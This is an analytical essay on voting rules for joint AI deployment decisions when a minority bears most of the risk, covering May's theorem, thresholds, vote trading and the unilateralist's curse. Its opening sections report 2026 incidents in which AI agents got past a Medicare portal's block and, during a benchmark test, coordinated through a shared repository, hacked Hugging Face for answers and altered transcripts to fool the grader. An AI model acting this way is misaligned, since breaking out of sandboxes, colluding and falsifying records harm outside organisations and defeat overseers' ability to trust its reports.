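# Decision rules for shared AI deployment decisions when a minority bears most of the risk

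## Who decides on an AI deployment and who bears its risk

A shared deployment decision is one that several AI developers or states make together about whether, when or how to use an AI system. Such decisions hardly exist yet, because the company that builds a system normally also decides on its use. Proposed joint AI projects would change that, as would any agreement among rivals to hold back a dangerous system. The voting parties, called members, would then need a rule for turning their separate views into one decision. They could choose majority voting, a higher threshold, vetoes, weighted votes, blocking rights for groups or a requirement of consent. These rules differ greatly in how they treat a member who expects to lose heavily while the others gain.

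The people who vote on a deployment, the people who gain from it and the people it could harm may be different. A developer gains from selling access to its system, as do its investors and customers, but the harm might fall on a hospital or ministry that never bought anything from the developer. A party's stake is how much better or worse off it is under one option than under another. The exposed minority are the few people or organizations, inside or outside the group that decides, on whom most of the possible harm would fall. Members of the group can at least argue and vote against a deployment, but outsiders depend on how much the members care about them, which is one argument for giving everyone affected a vote.

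### Two incidents in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, in this case by browsing the web.) According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was looking for figures on public medicine spending and found a way around the portal's block on some of the information. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in.

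Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports from tabled documents that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI was using it internally, probably as part of training or testing, and found the episode when it reviewed its evaluation and training runs.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, came to light in July. It happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the agents began to communicate through a software repository shared by their supposedly separate test environments, worked together to hack Hugging Face because they believed some of the answers were there, and then altered the transcripts of their activities to trick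 the automated grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the events. According to METR's figures, as reported in Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), around 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 of them took part in an attack.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worries that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. The incident can't settle that forecast, but it does show how late the people in charge understood what was going on. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to stop an AI system, OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in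 May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July.

Services Australia, which operates Medicare, and Hugging Face bore the consequences of these incidents but had no say in whether OpenAI should run the agents or how well it should contain them. The incidents provide little evidence about how dangerous released products are, and a shared rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to either. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want earlier ones recorded too, such as which evaluations a company runs. To prevent this kind of harm, a shared decision about "putting a system to use" has to cover internal use that can reach the live internet. But companies run evaluations constantly and no council of states could vote on each one, so members would presumably have to vote on general conditions for whole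 classes of use.

### Why the harm falls on a few

The same agent can be harmless to one organisation and a serious problem for another, most obviously because some organisations run older software. The Medicare portal was a legacy system, and after the break-in the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government platform. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Critical services that are slow or expensive to replace are likely to have more weaknesses of this kind.

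Weak incident response increases the harm, because an organisation can't limit the damage from an intrusion it doesn't notice. Australian officials at first missed the notice that OpenAI sent on 10 September, and Kwon agreed that without the notice the breach might never have come to light. An organisation that misses intrusions will also tend to underestimate its own stake, which matters for any rule that relies on members to know and report how much they could lose.

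Some parties are also more likely targets than others. The agents targeted Hugging Face because of what they expected to find there. Kwon told the inquiry that other people could deliberately use agents in the same way, and a bank, a power grid or a state with determined enemies faces more risk from that than most.

Finally, a developer that takes a risk with a new system also collects the income if all goes well, which it can weigh against the possible damage. An agency that runs a statistics portal receives little or none of that income, so even a small probability of harm outweighs what it gains from the deployment.

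The minority that bears most of the risk can still include many organisations. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, but they are a tiny group compared with everyone who uses or profits from the company's products.

### Who decides at present

Each developer decides for itself whether to deploy a system, within national law and its own voluntary commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories, outsiders can "ask, warn or publish" but can't stop anything. Governments can regulate, though only within their borders. Some laws apply after the event. A company may face product liability if its system causes damage, and Australia is still considering whether the Medicare breach violated its laws.

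Developers can also change their voluntary commitments. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She also describes two decisions that OpenAI made alone in her account of Astra, its model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, and it later released Astra even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

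In September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said in public that AI was improving too fast. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, their position is that none of them can slow down alone. Amodei, whose essay of 12 September started the exchange, separated what one company can do alone from what requires others, and proposed three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, needs coordination across the industry and some help from government. The third needs agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the first step, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct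 but said that the details needed work.

They say they need one another because of competition. By July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". A company that waits risks losing customers, investors and its best researchers to faster rivals.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, didn't accept this. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most advanced models, so they can simply slow down and should stop pretending that they need permission. He is literally right that they can slow down, and both companies have since held back some of their work. But a company that slows down alone takes the whole loss and gets only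 part of the safety, because its rivals carry on. The more defensible version of the claim, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also use, is that "none can slow the others".

Sacks's point about the duopoly still has some force, because if two companies do set the pace, an agreement between them would achieve much of what Amodei wants. It's unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow one, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The agreement would also be a shared deployment decision made only by two companies that both profit from deployment.

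Little of this had changed by the start of December 2026. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls that delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, legislation has become more likely since the Democrats' midterm victories.

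Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals to Congress, which include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent testing with government authority to block a model that looks unsafe. Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Whether or not he is right, the plan would move the power to stop a deployment from one company to one government, and an Australian agency would still have no vote.

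### Winning coalitions, the status quo and two cases

A decision rule has two parts. The first is a list of winning coalitions, which are the sets of members whose agreement is enough to pass a proposal. The second is the status quo, which is what happens if no proposal passes.

With five members, A to E, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of supporters, from nobody to everybody, and the list marks each as winning or not. In a sensible list, a winning set still wins when another member joins it. Under simple majority, 16 sets win, made up of ten with three members, five with four, and the full set. If A decides alone, the 16 sets that contain A win, so B, C, D and E together lose, although they would win under majority rule. If everyone has to agree, only the full set wins. The present arrangement for a system that A has built is close to A deciding alone, and outsiders appear in none of the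 sets.

The status quo matters as much as the list of members. If all five members must agree and the system stays unused until a proposal passes, E can prevent deployment by refusing. If A is instead free to deploy until a restriction passes, A can block any restriction, and E cannot stop deployment by refusing. Today, deployment is mostly allowed until a restriction passes.

The rules can be compared by applying them to the same two invented cases. In both, five members decide whether to deploy one system. The status quo, leaving the system unused, counts as zero for everyone.

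| Member | Large-loss case | Small-loss case |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 |
| B | +3 | +3 |
| C | +2 | +2 |
| D | +1 | +1 |
| E | −15 | −6 |
| Total | −5 | +4 |

E is the exposed minority. Unlike Services Australia and Hugging Face, it has a seat. Four members gain and E loses in both cases, which differ only in the size of E's loss. That size determines whether the members as a whole have a net gain or a net loss.

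The numbers are expected values, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then summed. E's −15 could stand for a 10% chance of losing 150 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. A 4% chance of the same loss gives −6. Two members who disagree only about whether the probability is 10% or 4% would therefore place the decision in different cases, because the total changes sign at 1 in 15, or just under 7%. Nobody can currently estimate the risks of an advanced AI system nearly that precisely. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, while Il Foglio doubts that a global agreement is needed to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment. An expected value also does not distinguish a certain loss of 15, which E might absorb, from a small chance of a loss that would ruin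 it.

The common scale is just as open to dispute. Adding up the columns assumes that one unit means the same to A as to E. If the units are money, the same sum will usually matter more to a poor state than to a rich company, and no market price converts a developer's revenue into a hospital's working computers. Together A, B, C and D gain 10, so the small-loss total turns negative if each unit of E's loss counts for more than 1⅔ units of the others' gain. The large-loss total turns positive if each unit counts for less than two thirds. A member that wants the deployment therefore has a reason to argue for a low weight on E's loss as well as a low probability, and E has a reason to argue that both are high.

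## Majority rule and unequal stakes

Under simple majority, deployment passes by four votes to one in both the large-loss and small-loss cases, even though the total is negative in the large-loss case. E has one vote however much it stands to lose. Two well-known theorems support majority voting, but each relies on an assumption that causes trouble when deployment threatens one member far more than the rest.

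### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides, states them roughly as follows:

- Every combination of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- The result depends on how many members vote each way and not on who they are.
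- If every member switched sides, the result would switch too. This condition, called neutrality, treats the two options alike.
- If an option is winning or tied and one member moves towards it, that option wins outright.

The proof starts from the second condition, under which only the numbers for and against matter. Suppose that they are equal and that deployment wins. If everyone then switched sides, neutrality would require deployment to lose, but the numbers would be the same as before, so the result would have to be the same. Equal numbers must therefore give a tie. If one abstaining member then votes for deployment, the fourth condition makes deployment win, and it keeps winning with each further supporter. By neutrality, the same holds for the other option.

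May's theorem depends on all four conditions, and for each one Hansen gives a rule that violates only that condition. Counting one member's vote twice violates only equal treatment of members, and requiring a two-thirds vote for one option violates only neutrality. So a rule that protects E better than simple majority has to violate at least one condition, most likely equal treatment (if E gets extra votes) or neutrality (if deployment needs a higher threshold).

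The theorem also doesn't account for stakes, because a member can only support an option, oppose it or be indifferent. A's +4 and E's −15 therefore count as one vote each.

### Deploying and waiting are different kinds of option

In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) explain neutrality as the principle that no candidate should get special treatment. Neutrality is easiest to defend in elections, because candidates are people and are owed a fairness that deployment plans are not.

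If members can't undo a deployment but can always deploy later, they have a good reason to treat the two options differently. Suppose the five members don't know which case they are in, but think the small-loss case is 90% likely. Deploying now has an expected total of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1. Waiting until they know, and deploying only in the small-loss case, has an expected total of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is better if the delay reduces the total by less than 0.5.

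This alone doesn't justify a biased rule, because the members could consider the value of waiting when they vote. But A, B, C and D gain the same amounts in both cases, so they have nothing to learn from waiting and any delay makes them worse off. Only E benefits from the information, and E has only one vote. A rule that makes deployment harder to pass than waiting would correct for that.

Waiting can also be irreversible. A medical system that arrives a year late cannot help patients who died in the meantime, and a rival may use the year to deploy something worse. Neutrality is more reasonable in such cases. A rule that favours caution must also specify which option is harder to pass. Developers are mostly free to deploy until a restriction passes, so requiring a two-thirds majority for any change to the status quo would make it harder to restrict systems that are already running.

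### How often each member loses

The second theorem comes from the political scientist Douglas Rae. He asked which rule people would choose if they didn't know what issues would come up and wanted to be on the losing side as rarely as possible. His answer was simple majority, which Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

In the simplest version, each member is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others. Majority rule always defeats the smaller side, so no other rule produces fewer defeats in total. The members are interchangeable, so each can expect an equal share of the defeats. With five members, each loses 5 votes in 16 on average, or about 31%. If proposals needed all five votes, each member would lose about 47% of the time.

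E isn't interchangeable with the others. Majority rule still keeps the total number of defeats as low as possible, but nearly all of those defeats can fall on E when the other four tend to agree. Even if E always votes against deployment, E loses only 5 times in 16 when the others are each equally likely to vote for or against it, independently of one another. But if each of the others favours deployment 90% of the time, E loses about 95% of the votes and each of the others about 10%.

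A group in E's position is a persistent minority, one that loses repeatedly because votes keep splitting the same way. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, point out that this can happen even when the proposals are unrelated. AI deployments will often be closely related, since each new model that is good at finding software flaws threatens the same older computer systems.

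Rae's standard also counts every defeat equally, however much the loser has at stake. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, imagines a pub whose customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. One third of the customers desperately want football, another third can't accept an entrance fee, and the remaining third are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds slightly prefer the opposite. Every customer therefore wins two votes out of three but loses the one that matters most to them, and none of them comes to the pub that night.

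### When the majority option has the larger total

If every member has the same stake s, and k of n members support a proposal, the total is sk − s(n − k) = s(2k − n), which is positive exactly when k is more than half of n. So majority rule always selects the option with the larger total when stakes are equal.

When stakes are unequal, a proposal increases the total only if the ratio of supporters to opponents is greater than the ratio of the average loss to the average gain. Both cases have four supporters, one opponent and an average gain of 2.5, so deployment increases the total only if E loses less than 10. E loses 15 in the large-loss case and 6 in the small-loss case, so deployment passes the test only in the small-loss case.

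Simple majority can even be worse than never changing anything. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, give an example with three members. Two of them are each about equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, and the third is about equally likely to gain or lose 1. If two votes are enough, the reform often passes with the votes of the third member and one of the others while the remaining member loses 100, and the average result is a loss of about 17 per proposal. The best rule with equal votes in this example requires all three to agree, and gives an average gain of about 2.6.

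Unequal stakes may matter less in a very large electorate. Pivato (2014) shows that if certain plausible random processes generate people's stakes, majority voting in a large population will very probably select the option with the largest total benefit. A council of five members, or even fifty, is too small to rely on this result. E's large loss also results from its exposure rather than from chance, so there is no reason to expect an equally large gain elsewhere to cancel it.

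The vote can also better reflect the total gain or loss if members care about one another. Suppose each member gives another's gain or loss 30% of the weight it gives its own. In the large-loss case, the results for everyone but C add up to −7, so C values deployment at 2 − 2.1 = −0.1. D values it at 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Both now join E in voting against deployment, which fails three to two. In the small-loss case, A, B, C and D all still want it. Moderate concern for others is therefore enough for majority rule to get both cases right, though it's doubtful that rival companies or states have even that much.

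### The price of equal votes

Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, a draft paper, measures how much a group loses in total by giving everyone an equal vote. In his model, members choose between two options. Each member has some probability of preferring the first, and an average stake for when it prefers the first and for when it prefers the second. Preferences are independent, and members vote for what they prefer. A rule's welfare in a given decision is the amount by which the chosen option's total exceeds the other's, which is negative if the rule selects the worse option. Averaging over all the possible preferences gives W. The price of one person, one vote is then

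price = 1 − W(best rule with equal votes) / W(best rule of any kind).

The best rule of any kind is a majority rule with votes weighted by stake.

Azrieli's main result is for groups in which all members have the same probability of preferring the first option and each has as much at stake on one side as on the other. Simple majority is then the best rule with equal votes. If the stakes become more unequal but their sum doesn't change, the price rises or stays the same, because W under simple majority depends only on the sum, while the best weighted rule does at least as well when a few members hold more of it. The price is highest when each member is equally likely to prefer either option, and lower when landslides are likely.

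We can apply this to the five members by keeping the size of their stakes but making each equally likely to gain or lose. With the stakes of the large-loss case, E has more at stake than all the others combined, so the best rule lets E decide, and W is 15. Under simple majority W is 9.375, which is 37.5% lower. With the stakes of the small-loss case, W is 6.75 under the best rule and 6 under simple majority, which is 11% lower. If all five had equal stakes, W would be the same under both rules.

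The welfare loss is greatest when all members but one are almost indifferent. It is then 62.5% in a group of five and approaches 100% as the group grows. These figures depend partly on Azrieli's choice to count a wrong decision as negative welfare. If a wrong decision counts as zero welfare, the loss in the same situation is 31% with five members and approaches 50% as the group grows.

These percentages don't apply directly to a persistent minority, since they assume that E is as likely to gain as to lose. Azrieli notes that when members differ in how likely they are to favour an option, making stakes more equal can even increase the welfare loss from majority rule. The percentages also measure only the loss in total welfare, not who bears the losses. In the small-loss case as it stands, majority rule selects the option with the larger total, so the measured loss is zero even though E is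 6 worse off.

### Making up for losses over many votes

Defenders of majority rule often reply that a minority can trade votes to win back what it loses. A member gives up its vote on an issue it cares little about in return for another member's vote on an issue that matters more to it. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put this practice, also called logrolling, at the centre of their analysis of majority rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). But in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020), a review of theory and experiments, Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient.

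E would find it hard to trade votes. Casella and Macé credit William Riker and Steven Brams with the observation that a trade between two members can benefit both only if each gives up a vote that decides an outcome. No single vote decides a 4–1 outcome. If E obtained D's vote, deployment would still pass 3–2, so E needs both C and D. They gain only 2 and 1 from deployment, while E loses 15, which leaves plenty of room for a bargain in principle. But E has to offer votes that decide other issues in return, and if the same four members also vote together on those issues, E's vote never decides anything. Trading therefore works best for members whose allies change from one issue to the next, and a persistent minority doesn't have such allies.

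Vote trades can also harm members who take no part in them. Riker and Brams constructed an example with three voters and six proposals. Without trading, all six proposals pass and each voter gets a payoff of 2. Any two voters can then make a trade in which each of them gains 2 and the third voter loses 6. After each pair has made one trade, all six proposals fail and everyone ends up with 0.

Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, estimated how common harmful trades would be if voters didn't know their trading partners' preferences. He took the strength of Americans' views on economic inequality and government regulation from a national election survey, and calculated which trades members of an imaginary 11-person committee would offer. Only about 38.5% of the trades increased the committee's expected total welfare. But when supporters of a proposal are nearly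 indifferent and opponents feel strongly, about 95% of trades in his model are beneficial, although the gains shrink once everyone can trade. So vote trading might well help an exposed minority against a nearly indifferent majority, but a developer that expects a large income from a deployment cares strongly about the outcome.

Casella and Macé are more optimistic about rules that let members move their own votes between decisions, because a member then needs no trading partner. Under one such rule, storable votes, E might receive five votes to use over five decisions. It could put all five on one deployment and defeat four opponents who cast one vote each. It would then have no votes left for the other four decisions, and if the opponents expected this, they could beat it by casting two extra votes between them.

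Biard and colleagues propose a different correction, in which the winners of one vote have less weight in the next. Their example is a committee of five in which four members gain from the first project and one loses, much like the two cases here. The losing voter keeps a weight of 1 in the second vote and each winner has 0.6. This change is too small to help, because the loser still needs two allies to win, as under simple majority. One ally is enough only if the winners' weight is below 0.5, and the loser can win alone only if it is below 0.25. A low weight also gives supporters a reason to vote against a project they expect to pass anyway, to keep their full weight for the next vote.

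Even if one of these schemes works as intended, it compensates E through later decisions, so it helps only if there are later decisions and E is still able to benefit from them. If E's −15 is a 10% chance of a loss that would destroy it, winning a later vote can't help E after that loss. More decisions would then make E's position worse. Over ten deployments, each with an independent 10% chance of ruin, E has a 65% chance of being ruined. If it used stored votes to stop two of the ten, the chance would still be 57%.

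## How many members must agree

A simple majority of five members is three votes, but the group could require any number from one to five. The same four members support deployment in both the large-loss and small-loss cases, so a threshold of four or fewer allows it in both, and a threshold of five blocks it in both. The choice of threshold matters more when members are unsure whether a system is dangerous, because it affects how often the group releases a dangerous system and how often it holds back a safe one.

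### When one approval is enough

With a threshold of one, any member can deploy alone. This is roughly the present arrangement when several companies can build similar systems. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that this rule produces too many harmful actions even if everyone cares only about the common good, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose that a deployment would do more harm than good, and that each member estimates its value independently. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The deployment goes ahead if the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If each of N members wrongly approves with probability p, the probability that at least one does so is

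1 − (1 − p)^N,

which approaches 1 as N grows. This is the unilateralist's curse. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but with four members the probability that someone does is already about 50%.

One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

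A member can reduce the problem without talking to the others by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If three rivals could have released a similar system and all held back, they may have noticed a danger that the fourth missed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this justifies when the true value and the errors in members' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. With two members, each should act only if its estimate of the value is above 0.54, and with four only if it is above 1. But each member must know roughly how many others face the same choice, and competition encourages less caution. If a company relaxes its safeguards after a rival's release, as OpenAI's framework allows, one company's mistake makes a second more likely.

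The paper also recommends a majority vote but does not settle who should vote. A vote limited to those able to deploy excludes any company that stopped developing the technology because it judged it too dangerous, so the voters will tend to be those more enthusiastic about the technology. It also excludes everyone else the deployment would affect. But a member that intends to deploy regardless of the result has a weak claim to a vote that binds the others.

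The main objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that their principle might not have improved history overall. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority. Neither side has a systematic count of cases. The historical record is also a weak guide for AI deployment, since most past dissenters couldn't do damage on the scale that worries Amodei.

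### Two kinds of error

Suppose five members each judge whether a system is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The group releases an unsafe system when enough members wrongly approve it, and holds back a safe one when too few approve.

| Approvals needed | Releases an unsafe system | Holds back a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
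| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five members to approve almost eliminates unsafe releases, but it also holds back two of every five safe systems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic member decides.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally common. If exactly three members approve, the odds are 9 to 1 that the system is safe, since two of the approvals cancel the two rejections, leaving one. If exactly four approve, three approvals are left, and the odds are 9³ = 729 to 1. The group should therefore require a fourth approval only if releasing an unsafe system is more than 9 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and a fifth only if it is more than 729 times as bad. A ratio above 729 is plausible if an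 unsafe system could cause a catastrophe and holding back a safe one means a few months' delay.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why majority voting does well in this example. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With five members, the majority is right 99.1% of the time if each member is right 90% of the time, and 68% of the time if each is right 60% of the time. The effect reverses when members are right less than half the time, so if each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

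The two errors need not be equally common either. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a military alliance of four states that must decide whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. He tries 14 combinations of how often each state votes to retaliate after a real attack and after a false alarm. With equal votes, the best threshold is usually two of the four, which Aambø calls majority rule although it is only half. The alliance then retaliates after about 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms, leaving out one combination in which the states are close to guessing. A low threshold works well because, in nearly all of his combinations, states fail to vote for retaliation after a real attack more often than they vote for it after a false alarm, and his measure treats both errors as equally bad.

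Members deciding on AI may err in the opposite direction, because competition tempts them to believe that a system is safe. Suppose each of the five wrongly approves an unsafe system 30% of the time but wrongly rejects a safe one only 5% of the time. With three approvals needed, the group releases 16% of unsafe systems and holds back 0.1% of safe ones. With four needed, it releases 3.1% of unsafe systems and holds back 2.3% of safe ones. If the two errors are equally bad and unsafe systems are as common as safe ones, four is now the better threshold.

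A group is also more likely to release an unsafe system if supporters can bring a proposal back after a defeat. In the original example, when three approvals are needed, the probability of releasing an unsafe system is 0.86% in any one vote. If the members reassess the system from scratch each month and one successful vote is enough to deploy it, the probability over twelve monthly votes is 9.8%.

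### When members rely on the same evidence

All these figures assume that members err independently, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in a real coalition, where members share intelligence and influence one another. AI developers and states may well all read the same evaluation, probably from the company that built the system. In the extreme case where every member follows that evaluation and it is wrong 10% of the time, the group is also wrong 10% of the time, however many members must agree.

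Even partial dependence between members' errors removes most of the benefit of requiring five approvals instead of three. Suppose each of the five members still has a 10% probability of wrongly approving an unsafe system, but there is a 5% probability that a shared test misleads them all, and their other errors are independent. The probability of releasing the system is 27.5% if one approval is needed, 5.1% if three are needed and 5.0% if all five are needed. Raising the threshold from three to five prevents hardly any unsafe releases. If members wrongly reject safe systems with the same probabilities and the same dependence, it also raises the probability of holding back a safe system from 5.1% to 27.5%.

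In the Hugging Face attack, the agents altered transcripts, which could have misled everyone who relied on them. A second test that doesn't use the same logs would protect against such an error better than two more votes. It would make sense for members to commission their tests separately and discuss the results afterwards. Pooling several independent tests is better than voting on them separately, because members can compare how strong the evidence is as well as whether it supports deployment.

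### Votes on facts and votes on interests

Condorcet's argument applies only to questions that have the same correct answer for everyone, such as whether a system can escape its test environment. Whether to deploy the system may not be such a question.

In the two cases, the total depends on whether E's possible loss of 150 is more or less likely than 1 in 15. The members could usefully combine their judgements on that question. If they vote on deployment instead, the result is four votes to one even if nobody has looked at the evidence, so the vote does not show how likely the loss is.

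The members could therefore vote on the facts before they vote on deployment. But A wants to deploy and has a reason to call the risk low, while E opposes deployment and has a reason to call it high. Evaluators who gain nothing from either answer would be more reliable, if neither side can choose them alone. Their finding still wouldn't settle who should bear the loss. Even if everyone accepts that the probability is 4%, the total is positive but E still expects to lose 6.

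### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreement

Buchanan and Tullock, who defended vote trading, also proposed a way to choose a threshold when interests conflict. They imagine a person choosing a rule for a whole class of future decisions. This person faces two costs, both of which depend on how many members must agree.

A person's expected loss from decisions that others make against their interests falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero under unanimity because every member has a veto. Losses from bargaining, in which Buchanan and Tullock include the value of agreements that never happen, rise with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity. If only four of five members have to agree, they can do without one who asks for too much, but if all five have to agree, each can hold out for most of the gain. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two losses.

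A calculation shows how this depends on how much a member could lose. Suppose each of five members is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. For each threshold, the second column below gives the probability that a particular member opposes a proposal that passes anyway. The agreement costs are invented, but they rise steeply near unanimity, as the theory predicts. The last three columns add this cost to the expected loss from being outvoted, for a member that loses 0.25, 6 or 15 each time it is outvoted.

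| Votes needed | Outvoted | Cost of agreement | Total, loss 0.25 | Total, loss 6 | Total, loss 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2.82 | 7.04 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 2.08 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The member with little to lose prefers a threshold of three, the one that could lose 6 prefers four, and the one that could lose 15 prefers five. Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar conclusion about different kinds of decision. They expect people to accept a slow and laborious procedure in return for protection when a decision could take away someone's basic rights or property.

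Members can agree on a threshold this way only if they don't yet know which side they will be on. Once A knows it will favour every deployment, it prefers a threshold of one, because it can't be outvoted into a deployment it dislikes. If E opposes every deployment and each of the others favours it 90% of the time, E is outvoted 66% of the time even with a threshold of four. E would want unanimity as well, given a loss of 6 each time.

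Even unanimity protects E only if the system stays unused until a proposal passes. Buchanan and Tullock state that complete protection would require everyone to agree to private actions as well as public ones.

The time and effort needed to reach agreement are hard to measure in practice. Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, compared majority and unanimity rule in a laboratory public goods game, in which participants decide about contributions that benefit the whole group. They found that majority rule can produce greater welfare, which challenges the special status Buchanan and Tullock give unanimity. The result counts against treating unanimity as the default, but the game involved contributions to a common benefit, not a decision that might ruin one participant.

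### Thresholds in international organisations

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply similar reasoning to states. They argue that existing voting systems are unsatisfactory mainly because it is hard to design one that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests, and only secondarily because of great-power politics. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, summarises their argument more fully. As the threshold rises, decision costs go up and "exploitation costs" go down, because the majority can outvote fewer states. Posner and Sykes expect groups with similar interests to choose lower thresholds. Where some states could lose far more than others from a bad decision, as E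 could, their argument favours a higher threshold.

The organisations that Forethought describes fit this pattern loosely. The World Health Organization decides most matters by simple majority but requires two thirds for its budget and for treaty amendments. The World Trade Organization requires three quarters to waive a member's obligations, and NATO requires unanimity. The strictest rules usually apply to security, money and changes to the founding treaty. In a survey, about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations considered those with consensus rules less effective at solving problems. Their impressions are only indirect evidence, though, and an organisation may use consensus because its problems are unusually contentious.

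States that accept majority rule often want the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more common in those with majority or weighted voting than in those that decide unanimously. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weaker states against later decisions that harm them. This insurance works if leaving ends the harm, as it might when the harm is a budget contribution. A state that leaves an AI body remains just as exposed to the systems the body has approved and loses its vote on future ones.

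### A higher threshold for expanding than for withdrawing

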